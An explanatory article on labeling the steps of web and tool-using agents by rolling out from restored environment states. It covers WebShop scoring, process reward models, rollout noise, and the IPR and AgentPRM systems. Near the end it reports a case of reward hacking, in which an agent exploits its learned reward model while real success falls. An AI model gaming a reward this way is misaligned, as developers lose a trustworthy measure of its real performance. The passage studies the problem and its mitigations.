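# Labeling the steps of web and tool-using agents by Monte Carlo rollouts from restored states

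## Why agent steps are labeled by playing on from them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions. The model writes an action, such as a click, a search or a command, software executes it, and the result comes back to the model as new text. This repeats until the task ends. To train agents, or to choose among candidate actions while an agent runs, developers need to know how good each action is. People can judge the actions, but this is slow and expensive. The alternative is to restore the website or machine to its state just after the action, let a model continue from there to the end several times, and use the share of successful runs as the action's label. Researchers first used this method on language models in mathematics, where continuing from a given point is easy, but it is much harder on websites and in software.

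### A shopping task

A good example is *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a mock online store used in much of the research on agents. It has 1.18 million products scraped from amazon.com and 12,087 shopping instructions written by crowd workers. One instruction asks for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that are easy to install. The agent starts on a search page. It can type a query, open a product from the results, choose options such as size or color, read the description, go back, or click "Buy", which ends the run.

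A *step* is one turn of the loop, made up of the model's reasoning, if it writes any, and the action that the environment executes. The *agent context* is the text the model sees at that point (the instruction, earlier actions, earlier pages). The *environment state* is everything outside the model that affects what happens next. In WebShop this is little more than the current page and the options selected so far, but in a real shop it also includes cookies, the cart and the seller's database. A *trajectory* is a whole run, from the first page to the purchase.

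The literature uses "state" more loosely than this. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) defines an agent's state as its history of observations and actions, which is the agent context. The two meanings seldom conflict until someone wants to return to an earlier state, because copying the history does not restore the shop.

At the end of the run comes the *outcome check*, the test that returns success, failure or a score. WebShop computes its score from attributes of the product that the agent never sees:

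score = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is low enough) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

An instruction might ask for black-and-blue waterproof sneakers with soft soles for under $90. It specifies two attributes, one option and a price, so the denominator of the score is 4. An agent that buys waterproof sneakers with hard soles, in the wrong color, for $80, scores 2/4. Only a score of 1 counts as success, though several products may earn it. The check needs no human and runs only once, at the purchase.

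### One score for many steps

A human shopper took eight actions to get a full score on an instruction to buy blackout shades. The shopper searched with a long query, opened a product, went back, searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades", opened a different product, picked the size, picked the color and bought it. The best-scoring agent that Yao and colleagues trained, a 2022 system far weaker than current models, took three actions on the same instruction and scored 0.2. It searched, opened a product and bought it. Its query asked for 65 inches instead of 66, it skipped the size and color options, and it may have opened the wrong product. The final score alone doesn't show which of these lowered it.

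It is no easier to tell which steps helped in a successful run. A human shopping for a hand-painted pillow cover took 17 actions, looked at several products, then returned to the first one and bought it, earning a full score. A training method that credits all 17 actions equally rewards looking at the other products as much as making the purchase. Looking at them may deserve that credit, since it ruled out the alternatives, but the final score isn't enough to tell.

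This is called the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) blame it for the slow or failed learning that often results when the only reward comes at completion. The WebShop experiments may be an example. Their agent first learned to imitate human shoppers, then trained further on the final score. The average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but the success rate slipped from 29.1% to 28.7%, and the average run shrank from 9.4 pages to 4.8. The agent had learned to buy sooner and chose the wrong options more often. Yao and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, but poor credit assignment would produce much the same results, so the experiments don't show which was responsible.

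### Judging results and judging steps

The natural remedy is to score the steps themselves. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) distinguished two kinds of supervision, and the field still uses their distinction. *Outcome supervision* gives feedback on whether the final result was right, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step. Either kind can be used to train a reward model, a second model that learns to judge the first one's work. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes both types of reward model. An outcome reward model takes a question and a complete solution and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) takes the question, the steps so far and the next step, and returns the probability that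 this next step is correct.

Uesato and colleagues compared two models on grade-school word problems, one trained by reinforcement on final answers and the other trained to imitate human solutions step by step. The models gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 23.5% for the first and 22.3% for the second. Among problems answered correctly, however, the outcome-trained model had made at least one faulty step in 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the imitating model. The raters disagreed often enough to make those last two figures rough, but the pattern is plausible because rewarding correct answers also rewards any bad reasoning that led to them.

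On harder problems step labels improved the answers too. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems. A PRM trained on these labels, choosing among many candidate solutions, picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems and beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting. The two reward models had learned from different data, so the team also ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of supervision changed. Step labels won at every data size. (In that comparison a large PRM stood in for the human labelers, who would have cost too much.)

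Cost was the obvious obstacle to doing this elsewhere. Lightman and colleagues could check final answers by machine but saw "no simple way to automate process supervision". For agents, it is also unclear what counts as a correct step. A line of algebra is either valid or invalid, but whether opening a product page to read the description helps depends on what the agent does next. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same point in its review of the field, stating that the correctness of a single action in an agent task has to be estimated from eventual outcomes.

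### What mathematics supplied

An automatic method followed within months. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, rather than as whether the step itself is correct. The method cuts a solution off after the step and has a language model, called the completer, finish it N times. If M of the N completions reach the known answer, the step's score is M/N. Each completion is a *rollout*, and the model that generates it is the *rollout policy*.

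They also tried a cruder version that marks a step as good if even one completion succeeds. They trained their reward model on these labels, with eight completions per step, because a yes-or-no label fitted standard training code. To check the labels, they annotated 160 steps by hand. With four completions from a 70-billion-parameter model, the crude labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. More completions made the crude labels less accurate, because each extra try raises the chance of a lucky success, while the M/N scores kept getting closer to the human annotations. The 86% is limited evidence for the quality of the training labels, because the sample is small and a different model, with 7 billion parameters, generated the completions for the training data.

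The step labels were good enough to improve training. Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved 77.9% of the grade-school problems before reinforcement learning, 81.8% after training against an outcome reward model, and 84.1% after training against the step-level one. On the harder MATH problems, it solved 28.6%, 31.3% and 33.0%, respectively. In both cases, outcome rewards alone produced more than half of the total gain.

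In mathematics, labeling a step by its potential rather than its correctness can give a wrong step a good label. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows a completer that receives a plainly wrong step, repairs the mistake and reaches the right answer. For someone who wants sound reasoning, the good label is an error in the data. It is much less clearly an error for a shopping agent. An agent that opens the wrong product can go back, so a label that treats the misstep as nearly harmless is about right. If the agent clicks "Buy" on the wrong product, every rollout from that point fails. The human annotators in the study by Uesato and colleagues also worked partly by this standard: they counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if nobody could reach the right solution without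 undoing it. Of these two criteria, only the second applies to clicks.

In the shades example, we would restore the shop to its state just after the query for 65 inches and have a model continue shopping from there eight times. Suppose one of those runs ends with a full score, and five of eight do when we repeat this after the query "66 x 66 blackout shades". The *step labels* are then 1/8 and 5/8, which show a difference between the two steps that the final score of 0.2 doesn't show. Eight runs is a small sample, and the labels describe the chances of the particular model that did the runs.

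### Older roots in reinforcement learning

Long before this method was applied to language models, reinforcement learning researchers estimated the worth of an action by simulating the current policy onward from it. Dimitri Bertsekas's textbook on dynamic programming discusses such estimates, and Lagoudakis and Parr built a learning method around rollouts in 2003. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) brought the idea to neural networks with a procedure called "vine". The current policy first plays some ordinary trajectories, the stems. The procedure then picks states along them, tries several actions from each, and plays a short rollout after every action, using the same random numbers throughout to reduce noise in the comparison. For a given number of estimates, vine measures the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's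 average behavior in that state, with far less noise than single trajectories do. However, it takes far more calls to the simulator and requires a system that can be reset to an arbitrary state. The better estimates also did not reliably produce better players. On seven Atari games, vine clearly beat the single-trajectory version on two, tied on one and scored lower on four, with only one training run per game.

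Returning to earlier states is useful for exploration as well as scoring. *Go-Explore* (2019) tackled games in which random play almost never finds a reward. Its algorithm keeps an archive of states it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. Returning is easiest when the world is deterministic and resettable, and loading a saved emulator state is faster than repeating the recorded moves. *First return, then explore* (2020) explains that the two phases are separate because an agent that explores on the way back tends to go off course before it arrives. Theorists often assume the ability to restart. For instance, *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2019) analyzes an algorithm that draws its starting states from a chosen distribution, takes a random action at a sampled state and rolls out the current policy from there. A weaker assumption, called *local access*,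 is that the learner can return only to states it has already visited. A web agent has this kind of access when its operators save the environment as it goes along.

### Copying a proof and copying a shop

Math-Shepherd did not have to restore an environment, because the text of a partial proof is its whole state. It could start eight continuations from the same point by sending the same prompt eight times. An agent's context is just as easy to copy, but the rest of its state is in a browser, a database, a file system or someone else's server. If eight models receive the same transcript, ending with a product in the cart, they still share one cart or have none.

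Even simple simulators hold more state than appears on the screen. To branch from restored states in an Atari game, *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) has to save the emulator's memory, its random-number generator, the buffers of recent frames, the record of lost lives and several counters. WebShop is easier to restore than most environments because its pages and search engine are deterministic, so repeating the recorded actions from the start leads back to the same state. A live shop may have changed its stock or prices in the meantime, and starting again does not cancel an order already placed there.

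Steps can also be labeled without restoring states. Choudhury has an agent play each task in a text-based household game many times from the beginning, and averages the results of all runs that take the same action after the same history. This needs no snapshots, but it relies on different runs reaching the same state by chance. Far fewer states qualified when one experiment needed several different actions from an identical state.

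A robot arm that has knocked over a cup cannot return to the moment before and try other movements. Tsao and colleagues rule out rollout-based step rewards for robots for this reason, since such rewards need many episodes from each state and robots cannot be reset at will. They instead train a classifier to distinguish the states and actions of successful episodes from those of failed ones, and use its output as the step reward. With this reward, a real arm exceeded 80% success on three manipulation tasks. However, the reward reflects what successful episodes had in common, which is weaker evidence about a particular movement than trying it repeatedly from the same position. Web and tool-using agents fall between proofs and robot arms in how easily their earlier states can be restored. Engineers can copy a browser, a database or a virtual machine if they control it and have built the means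 to do so, but they cannot copy a stranger's website.

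## How a step label is computed and how noisy it is

Suppose that engineers run their own copy of the shop and can save and restore it at will. To label one step, they do the following:

1. Let the agent execute the action and receive the page that comes back.
2. Save the environment state, along with the agent context, which now includes the new page.
3. Restore the saved state N times, as N separate copies, each with the same agent context.
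4. In every copy, have the rollout policy play on until it ends the task or runs out of steps.
5. Run the outcome check on each finished run, which gives N outcomes between 0 and 1.
6. Average the outcomes. The average is the step label.

An action that ends the task, such as "Buy", needs no rollouts because its label is the task's outcome. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) presented this estimator for agents in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* and ran it with five rollouts per step.

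### What the average estimates

Reinforcement learning has names for the quantities involved. Call the rollout policy μ. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected outcome when μ plays from s to the end. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected outcome when the agent takes action a in state s and μ plays the rest. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

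It measures how much the action changed the chance of success, compared with leaving the choice to μ. All three quantities depend on μ.

Rollouts that start after the agent takes action a in state s estimate Q(s, a). If the environment is deterministic, the action always leads to the same next state s′, so Q(s, a) equals V(s′). The label then has the same value whether it is assigned to the action or to the next state. Xiong and colleagues assign it to the action, while *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which uses their method for interpretability research, assigns it to the partial run up to s′.

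On a less predictable site, the two quantities differ. Suppose a search sometimes times out. A snapshot taken just after the search contains either the results or the error page, and rollouts from it measure the value of that one page. To estimate Q for the search, we would have to restore the state before the search and run the search again in every rollout.

Computing the advantage also requires an estimate of the value of the state before the action. In a deterministic environment, this estimate is already available if every step in the run is labeled, because the value before a step equals the label of the previous step. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses this equality to write the advantage as the difference between two consecutive action values.

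Q and the advantage rank actions from the same state identically, because V(s) is the same for all of them, but they can rank actions from different states differently. Setlur and colleagues give the example of a search that can keep only two candidates. One candidate action lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising state, and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking by Q keeps the first and drops the second, because Q reflects how promising the starting state was as well as how much the action helped.

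The difference between Q and advantage also matters when the labels serve as rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantage of any policy is a valid step reward, meaning that an agent that maximizes it also maximizes the real outcome. They also prove that Q can fail as a reward. In a deterministic environment, each advantage is the value after a step minus the value before it, so over a whole run the intermediate values cancel and the total is the final outcome minus the value of the starting state. Every run of a task begins in the same state, so the run with the highest total is the one with the best outcome. Q values don't cancel, so an agent that earns 0.75 for every visit to a page with a 75% chance of success can collect more by browsing such pages than by completing a purchase.

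Some researchers use the ratio of two success rates, rather than the difference that Setlur and colleagues use. *GenPRM* (2025) divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it and compares the ratio with a threshold. Sun, Du and colleagues divide by the success rate at the start of the problem and count a step as wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. A ratio adjusts for the difficulty of the task, but it is undefined if no rollout succeeded from the earlier state, and very unstable if only one or two did.

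### Two clicks and sixteen rollouts

On a pass-or-fail task, independent rollouts behave like tosses of a biased coin. If the true success rate is p, the standard error of the label, which is roughly its typical distance from p, is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

The error is largest when p is 0.5, and halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

Suppose an agent is looking at a page of search results for blackout shades. After it opens one product, 6 of 8 rollouts succeed, and after it opens another, 3 of 8 do. The labels are 0.75 and 0.375, with standard errors of about 0.15 and 0.17 when the observed rates are used in the formula. The gap between the labels is 0.375 and its standard error is √(0.15² + 0.17²), or about 0.23, so the gap is about 1.6 standard errors. This is suggestive but weak evidence that opening the first product is better, since assigning the nine successes at random among the sixteen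 rollouts would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 31% of the time.

The formula is unreliable when the estimated success rate is close to 0 or 1. If all eight rollouts fail, it gives a standard error of zero, although a step with a true success rate of 0.31 would produce eight failures about 5% of the time.

Small differences need far more rollouts. For two actions with success rates near p that differ by d, the gap equals two standard errors when each action gets

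N = 8p(1 − p) / d²

With p near 0.5 and d = 0.1, N is 200. This is a low standard, because the observed gap will still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Reaching two standard errors in 80% of comparisons takes about 400 rollouts per action. Large differences take far fewer rollouts to detect. For a gap of 0.3, the formula for N gives only about 22 per action.

If two actions succeed 55% and 45% of the time, eight rollouts of each rank them correctly in 56% of comparisons, tie them in 18% and reverse them in 26%. Advantages are noisy too, since each is the difference between two noisy labels. For success rates near 0.5 and eight rollouts per state, the standard error of an advantage is 0.25, which is probably more than most single clicks change the chance of success. The errors in neighboring steps' advantages are also correlated. If the rollouts after step 4 happen to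 go badly, step 4 looks worse than it was and step 5 looks better.

Choosing the action with the highest label adds an upward bias to the noise in that label. If five actions all have a true success rate of 0.5 and each gets eight rollouts, the highest of the five labels will be about 0.70 on average. Running fresh rollouts of the chosen action and using only those to estimate its success rate avoids this bias.

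### Why so few rollouts can be enough

Hardly anyone runs 200 rollouts per step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used eight in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They called the resulting estimates crude and high in variance, but doubted that the gains from running more would justify the extra compute.

Noisy labels are tolerable mainly because developers often train a PRM on them instead of using them one at a time. The share of successful rollouts is unbiased, meaning right on average, and the usual training losses push the PRM toward the average label of steps it treats as similar. A thousand similar clicks with eight rollouts each therefore give it eight thousand rollouts to learn from. This averaging removes only random error. It doesn't correct errors caused by a rollout policy that handles some kinds of page badly, and it doesn't help a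 method that acts on a single label directly.

A fixed compute budget can go toward more rollouts per step or toward labeling more steps. Setlur and colleagues varied this balance while training reward models for Gemma 9B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. With a small budget, it was better to cover more solutions with fewer rollouts per step, while a larger budget favored putting more compute into reducing the noise in each label. I expect the same pattern for agents, but the experiment involved no environment, and restoring a browser changes the relative time and compute the two options need.

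Xiong and colleagues provide some direct evidence on label quality for agents. In WebShop, they checked how the labels ordered pairs of actions against a separate scoring rule, which rates each page by how closely its products match the requested one. They kept only pairs whose labels differed by more than 0.35, and the labels put up to 82% of these in the same order as the scoring rule. Agreement rose with more rollouts and with a better rollout policy (Llama-2-13B, a small model from 2023, did best), though five rollouts did about as well as a larger number. The 82% is encouraging for so few rollouts, but the cutoff had already removed pairs with similar labels, and the scoring rule is itself rough. It rates a page of search results by the best product on it, whether or not the agent is likely to choose that product.

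The number of rollouts can also vary from step to step. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) starts with six rollouts per step in mathematics and adds more, up to 32, while the estimate remains uncertain. They sort the rollouts into clusters by length and by the model's confidence, then weight each cluster's success rate by the cluster's size. When we write out the formula, the cluster sizes cancel and leave the plain share of successful rollouts, so the clusters affect only when sampling stops.

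Sun and colleagues consider a simple count too dependent on chance when N is small, so they weight each rollout by the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely its text is under the model. I find this hard to justify as a way of estimating a success rate, because likely runs already appear more often in the sample and the formula as printed gives extra weight to the unlikely ones.

### Soft labels, thresholds and "any success"

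Researchers call the share of rollouts that succeed a *soft label* and a yes-or-no version of it a *hard label*. One kind of hard label counts a step as good if the share passes a threshold, such as one half. Another, which *Math-Shepherd* used for training, counts a step as good if any rollout succeeds. The table gives the chance that a step receives a good label under these rules.

| True success rate | Any of 4 succeeds | Any of 8 succeeds | Any of 32 succeeds | More than half of 8 succeed |
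|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 81% | under 1% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 83% | over 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | 36% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 94% |

Under the "any success" rule, a step with a true success rate of 0.2 gets a bad label 41% of the time with four rollouts (0.8⁴) and 17% of the time with eight (0.8⁸). More rollouts reduce this error but make it more likely that a weak step gets a good label. A step with a true success rate of 0.05 gets a good label 34% of the time with eight rollouts and 81% of the time with 32. With enough rollouts, any step with a nonzero success rate will be labeled good. The meaning of the label therefore depends on the number of rollouts, and datasets that use different numbers are not directly comparable.

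The rule also hides differences among good steps. A PRM trained on "any of 8" labels learns to predict the chance of at least one success in eight tries, which is 94% for a step with a success rate of 0.3 and over 99.9% for one with a rate of 0.6. Soft labels keep this difference. A threshold at one half separates good steps from poor ones but mislabels many steps with success rates near one half. For example, a step with a success rate of 0.6 succeeds in at most four of eight rollouts 41% of the time.

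Despite this, hard labels have done well in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on 3 million examples and found little difference between soft labels and "any of 8" labels. They then had a second language model judge the solutions and kept the half of the data on which the judge and the rollouts agreed. On the filtered data, hard labels were clearly better for choosing among solutions and finding the first error. They also tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and performance fell as the threshold rose.

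They explain that a line of a proof is either correct or not, but a correct line at the start of a hard problem may have a success rate of only 0.2, and a soft label of 0.2 trains the PRM to treat that line as flawed. *MM-PRM* (2025), which covers math problems with images, uses the same observation to argue for soft labels, because even sound steps get low scores on a hard problem and a threshold would label them as errors. Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different hard labels. The "any success" rule is lenient enough to avoid marking most sound steps as errors, but a high threshold is not.

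I think soft labels are the better default for agents, because clicks are seldom simply correct or incorrect. Zhang and colleagues themselves point out that rollouts produce data for a value model, which predicts future success, rather than for a model that judges whether a step is correct. Hard labels work in mathematics because the goal there is to judge correctness.

Comparing step labels with human judgments measures more than sampling noise. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared "any of 8" labels with human judgments of mathematical steps. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67% across seven rollout models, well below the 86% that Math-Shepherd reported for easier problems. Much of this disagreement would remain however many rollouts we ran, because a model that repairs a wrong step will keep repairing it.

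Very easy and very hard tasks produce labels of little use under any rule. If every rollout from every state fails, for example, all advantages are zero and the labels don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. *ReARTeR* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labeled the steps of an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Most questions got very high scores, while hard ones often got zero at every step. The team therefore first ran rollouts from the start of each question. They dropped questions on which every rollout succeeded, tried a stronger model on those with no successes, and dropped these too if the stronger model always failed or always succeeded. For the rest they used a threshold of 0.5.

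### Partial scores

In the examples so far, each rollout has either succeeded or failed. Those are the only outcomes in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, but WebShop and InterCodeSQL, a set of database tasks, also give partial scores. InterCodeSQL's score measures how much the records returned by the agent's query overlap with the correct ones. Xiong and colleagues average the outcomes in the same way for all three, but the averages mean different things. In ALFWorld, a label of 0.5 means a 50% chance of success. In WebShop, it could mean that the agent bought a perfect match in half of the rollouts and scored zero in the others, or that it bought the sneakers with hard soles in the wrong color in every rollout, scoring 2/4 each time.

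Partial scores usually make the labels less noisy. For outcomes between 0 and 1 with a given average, the spread is greatest when every outcome is either 0 or 1, so the coin-toss formula gives an upper limit on the noise. In the sneaker example, all the rollouts get the same score, so there is no visible noise. But partial scores also make the label favor safe, mediocre purchases. If only a perfect score counts as success, it makes sense to convert each outcome to 0 or 1 before averaging, even though this adds noise.

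### Step limits and temperature

Rollouts need a stopping point because an agent can click back and forth forever. *STEP* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which a run continues until the task ends or the agent reaches a step limit. In WebShop, a rollout that reaches the limit before buying anything scores zero, even if the right product is on the screen. The label therefore measures the chance of finishing within the limit. The human shopper who took 17 actions to find a pillow cover would have failed under a limit of ten.

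The label also depends on where the step count starts. If the limit covers the whole task, a rollout launched after step 8 of 10 has two steps left, and reading one more description may leave it too few to complete the purchase. If every rollout gets a fresh allowance, steps wasted before the snapshot don't reduce the number it has left. The whole-task limit is right if the deployed agent will face the same limit. The number of steps left is then effectively part of the state, so two visits to the same page can deserve different labels.

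*ProAct* (2026), which trains agents on games such as 2048, limits each rollout to T further steps and discounts later rewards. It multiplies a reward that comes k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is usually slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, a success ten steps away counts as 0.60. Discounting favors faster routes without an abrupt cutoff. Cutting a rollout short does less harm when points arrive during play, as they do in 2048, than when the only reward comes at the purchase.

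*Temperature* controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely continuation, so in a deterministic shop all eight rollouts are identical, and the label on a pass-or-fail task is either 0 or 1. Xiong and colleagues ran the rollouts at temperature 1 to get variety, while the agent whose actions they were judging ran at 0. This is a sensible compromise, but the labels then describe behavior more erratic than the agent's own. A step that begins a delicate sequence of clicks may get a lower label because some rollouts make mistakes, even if the agent would get the sequence right at temperature 0.

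### Independent rollouts

The standard errors above assume that rollouts are independent given the state and context they start from. Sharing that starting point is harmless because it is what the label describes, but sharing anything afterwards can make their outcomes depend on each other. If eight rollouts use one database, the first may buy the last set of shades in stock and cause the other seven to fail. A slow server can push all of them over a time limit together, and a fixed random seed can make them repeat each other's choices.

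If the outcomes of any two rollouts have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the label grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. For eight rollouts and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.4, so the eight carry about as much information as three independent ones. You can't tell from a label of 6 out of 8 whether the rollouts were correlated. When rollouts also interfere with each other, as with the last set of shades, the average is biased as well as noisy, and adding rollouts makes the bias worse.

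Correlation between the groups of rollouts for two different actions can be useful. If both groups face the same random events, such as the same stock changes, some of the noise cancels when we subtract one label from the other. The vine procedure of 2015 reused random numbers for this reason. The rollouts within each group still need separate copies of everything they can change.

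## Systems that train agents on rollout labels

The earliest of the systems below used step labels to build pairs of better and worse continuations, then trained the agent on those pairs. Most later ones train a reward model on the labels, then use it to train the agent or to choose among the actions the agent proposes. The systems also differ in how closely they follow the procedure of restoring a state and continuing from it. Two of the best known never restore a state in the middle of a task.

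### Comparing the agent with an expert

Xiong and colleagues introduced iterative step-level process refinement (IPR) in 2024 to find the steps where an agent does worse than an expert. The expert runs for WebShop, InterCodeSQL and ALFWorld came from GPT-4 and human players. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, first learns to imitate these runs. A frozen copy of the resulting agent then generates all the rollouts.

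At each step of an expert run, the agent receives the expert's history up to that point and finishes the task on its own. This gives two actions from the same state, the expert's and the agent's. The method labels each action by running five rollouts after it. It counts the agent's action as a mistake if the expert's label is higher by more than a set margin and the agent's attempt ended with a lower score than the expert's run. When it finds a mistake, it pairs the rest of the expert's run with the rest of the agent's attempt.

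The agent learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text and needs no separate reward model. Xiong and colleagues add a second DPO term that compares whole runs. They also add a term that trains the agent to imitate the better run, because DPO alone can widen the gap between two runs without making the better one more likely. They then repeat the process with the improved agent. Each label concerns one action, but the pair also includes everything that follows that action. If the agent opens the wrong product and then sensibly goes back, training therefore discourages going back as well.

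The main comparison is with exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which applies DPO to whole successful and failed runs without step labels. The table gives average scores out of 100 for Llama-2-7B. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training method | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings | Average |
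|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 60.6 |
| PPO on final outcomes | 64.2 | 52.4 | 22.1 | 29.1 | 42.0 |
| PPO on step labels | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 66.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 69.4 |

The three-point lead over ETO is modest, and its size depends on when training stops. On WebShop, IPR scored 63.7 after two rounds, 68.2 after three, 71.3 after four and 68.1 after five. The table shows the best round for both methods, which inflates both scores, and the WebShop and InterCodeSQL tests have only 200 tasks each. But IPR beat ETO on those two benchmarks with three other base models as well, by 2.3 to 5.8 points, so the lead is probably real.

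Removing one part of IPR at a time gives better evidence about the labels themselves. Without the step-level DPO term, the score fell by 4.9 points on WebShop, 3.3 on InterCodeSQL and 4.5 on the new ALFWorld settings. Without the whole-run term, it fell by only 1.1, 2.0 and 2.3 points. Removing the imitation term lowered the score most, especially on InterCodeSQL, where it dropped to 31.7. The two versions of PPO are harder to compare. On ALFWorld, PPO did much better with step labels than with final outcomes, but the final-outcome version had fallen far below the agent it started from, which looks more like unstable training than poor credit assignment.

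### How good the pairs were, and what they cost

The 82% agreement reported in the previous section was measured on easier pairs than the ones IPR trained on. That test required labels to differ by more than 0.35, but Xiong and colleagues set the margin at 0.01 for training on WebShop. With five rollouts per action, that margin admits almost any difference, including many that chance alone would produce. Agreement among the training pairs was therefore probably lower than 82%, and much of the filtering must have come from the requirement that the agent's attempt end with a lower score. The margins for InterCodeSQL and ALFWorld were stricter, at 0.1 and 0.5.

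Xiong and colleagues say IPR takes three times as long to train as ETO, but their detailed timings for WebShop show a smaller gap. On eight A100 graphics processors, imitation took 1 hour, ETO 2.5 hours and three rounds of IPR 5.3 hours, about twice as long as ETO. After those three rounds, IPR was only 0.8 points ahead of ETO on WebShop. Its best score came after a fourth round, which at the same pace would bring the total to about 7 hours, or 2.8 times ETO's. This may explain the threefold figure.

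They also tried replacing new rollouts with the predictions of a reward model, which was built from Llama-2-7B and trained on 70,000 labeled WebShop actions. The Llama-2-7B agent scored 68.9 with predicted labels, 71.3 with live rollouts and 67.4 with ETO. Llama-3-8B scored 70.6 with predicted labels, 72.0 with live rollouts and 66.2 with ETO. The predictions thus kept about three-quarters of the gain over ETO for Llama-3-8B, but under 40% of it for Llama-2-7B. One would expect the reverse, because the training data contained Llama-2-7B's actions and none of Llama-3-8B's. Differences of one or two points may be partly noise, but live rollouts beat the predictions for all three models tested.

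### Averaging over whole runs

IPR needs expert runs and an environment that can return to any point along them. AgentPRM (Choudhury, 2025) needs neither, apart from an initial stage of imitation. It labels each step by averaging over matching complete runs, as described earlier, with later rewards discounted. It finds the matches in a dictionary, using a hash of each step's history and action. Choudhury found this much simpler than a tree search, in which the runs have to wait for each other.

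Most labels are probably based on very few runs. ALFWorld has 3,257 training games, so 10,000 runs spread evenly would give about three per game. Runs of the same game may share their first few steps, but once their histories diverge, each label is the outcome of a single run. Most of the averaging therefore has to happen as the PRM learns from similar steps in different games.

In each training cycle, a Llama-3.2-3B agent collects runs, a second 3B model (the PRM) learns to predict the labels, and the agent then trains on the PRM's scores. For this last stage, the agent writes two responses to the same recorded history, the PRM ranks them, and DPO moves the agent toward the higher-ranked one. This stage takes little compute because it doesn't run the environment. Over three cycles, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. It reached 91.0% when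 the PRM also picked the best of 16 proposed responses at every turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, scored 76.1% with the same prompt and no training on the game.

It is unclear how many runs this took. Choudhury describes the experiment as using 10,000 per cycle, but a later comparison lists the same success rates for the first two cycles as the result of 70,000 runs. The difference matters for anyone planning a similar project, especially since the experiments that clearly used 10,000 runs were unstable. In one, success fell from about 64% to 32% before recovering.

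The first cycle could also be improved without better labels. Choudhury kept the starting agent and the PRM the same and changed only the agent's training histories, taking half of them from an expert's runs, which raised success after one cycle from 73.9% to 82%. Adding a line to the prompt that told the agent to try different strategies raised it to 84%. Both changes gave the same PRM better actions to choose from. A step label can reward a good action only if the agent proposes it, so a lack of good proposals can look like a problem with the labels.

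### When the agent outgrows its reward model

Training an agent against a learned PRM, unlike training it on the rollouts themselves, risks *reward hacking*, or over-optimization, in which the agent finds responses that the PRM overrates. This happened to Choudhury's agent. With a PRM trained on 10,000 runs, it reached about 82% success and then, after 400 training steps, fell to 70%, while the PRM's scores on validation data rose throughout.

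This decline showed up only in the real success rate, which takes new runs in the environment to measure. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge once the agent over-optimized the reward, but all the scores rose together. The PRMs may have shared blind spots, since they all learned from runs by the same agent.

Choudhury limits the damage by penalizing the agent for moving away from the previous cycle's agent and by retraining the PRM on new runs each cycle. The penalty uses the previous cycle's agent instead of the original one because the PRM was trained on that agent's runs and predicts most reliably near the behavior in them. When runs are scarce, it also helps to replace each label with the average of that label and the step's advantage under an older reference agent, estimated from 70,000 of that agent's runs. In the 10,000-run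 setting, this made progress steady and took the agent to 82%, compared with the reference agent's 65%, but the added stability depended on having seven times as many runs from the reference agent.

### Promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) also use the name *AgentPRM*, but for a different method. They want a PRM to capture both a step's *promise* (its action value) and its *progress* (its advantage). Their model learns to predict the action value, and a second training term penalizes errors in the difference between its predictions for consecutive steps.

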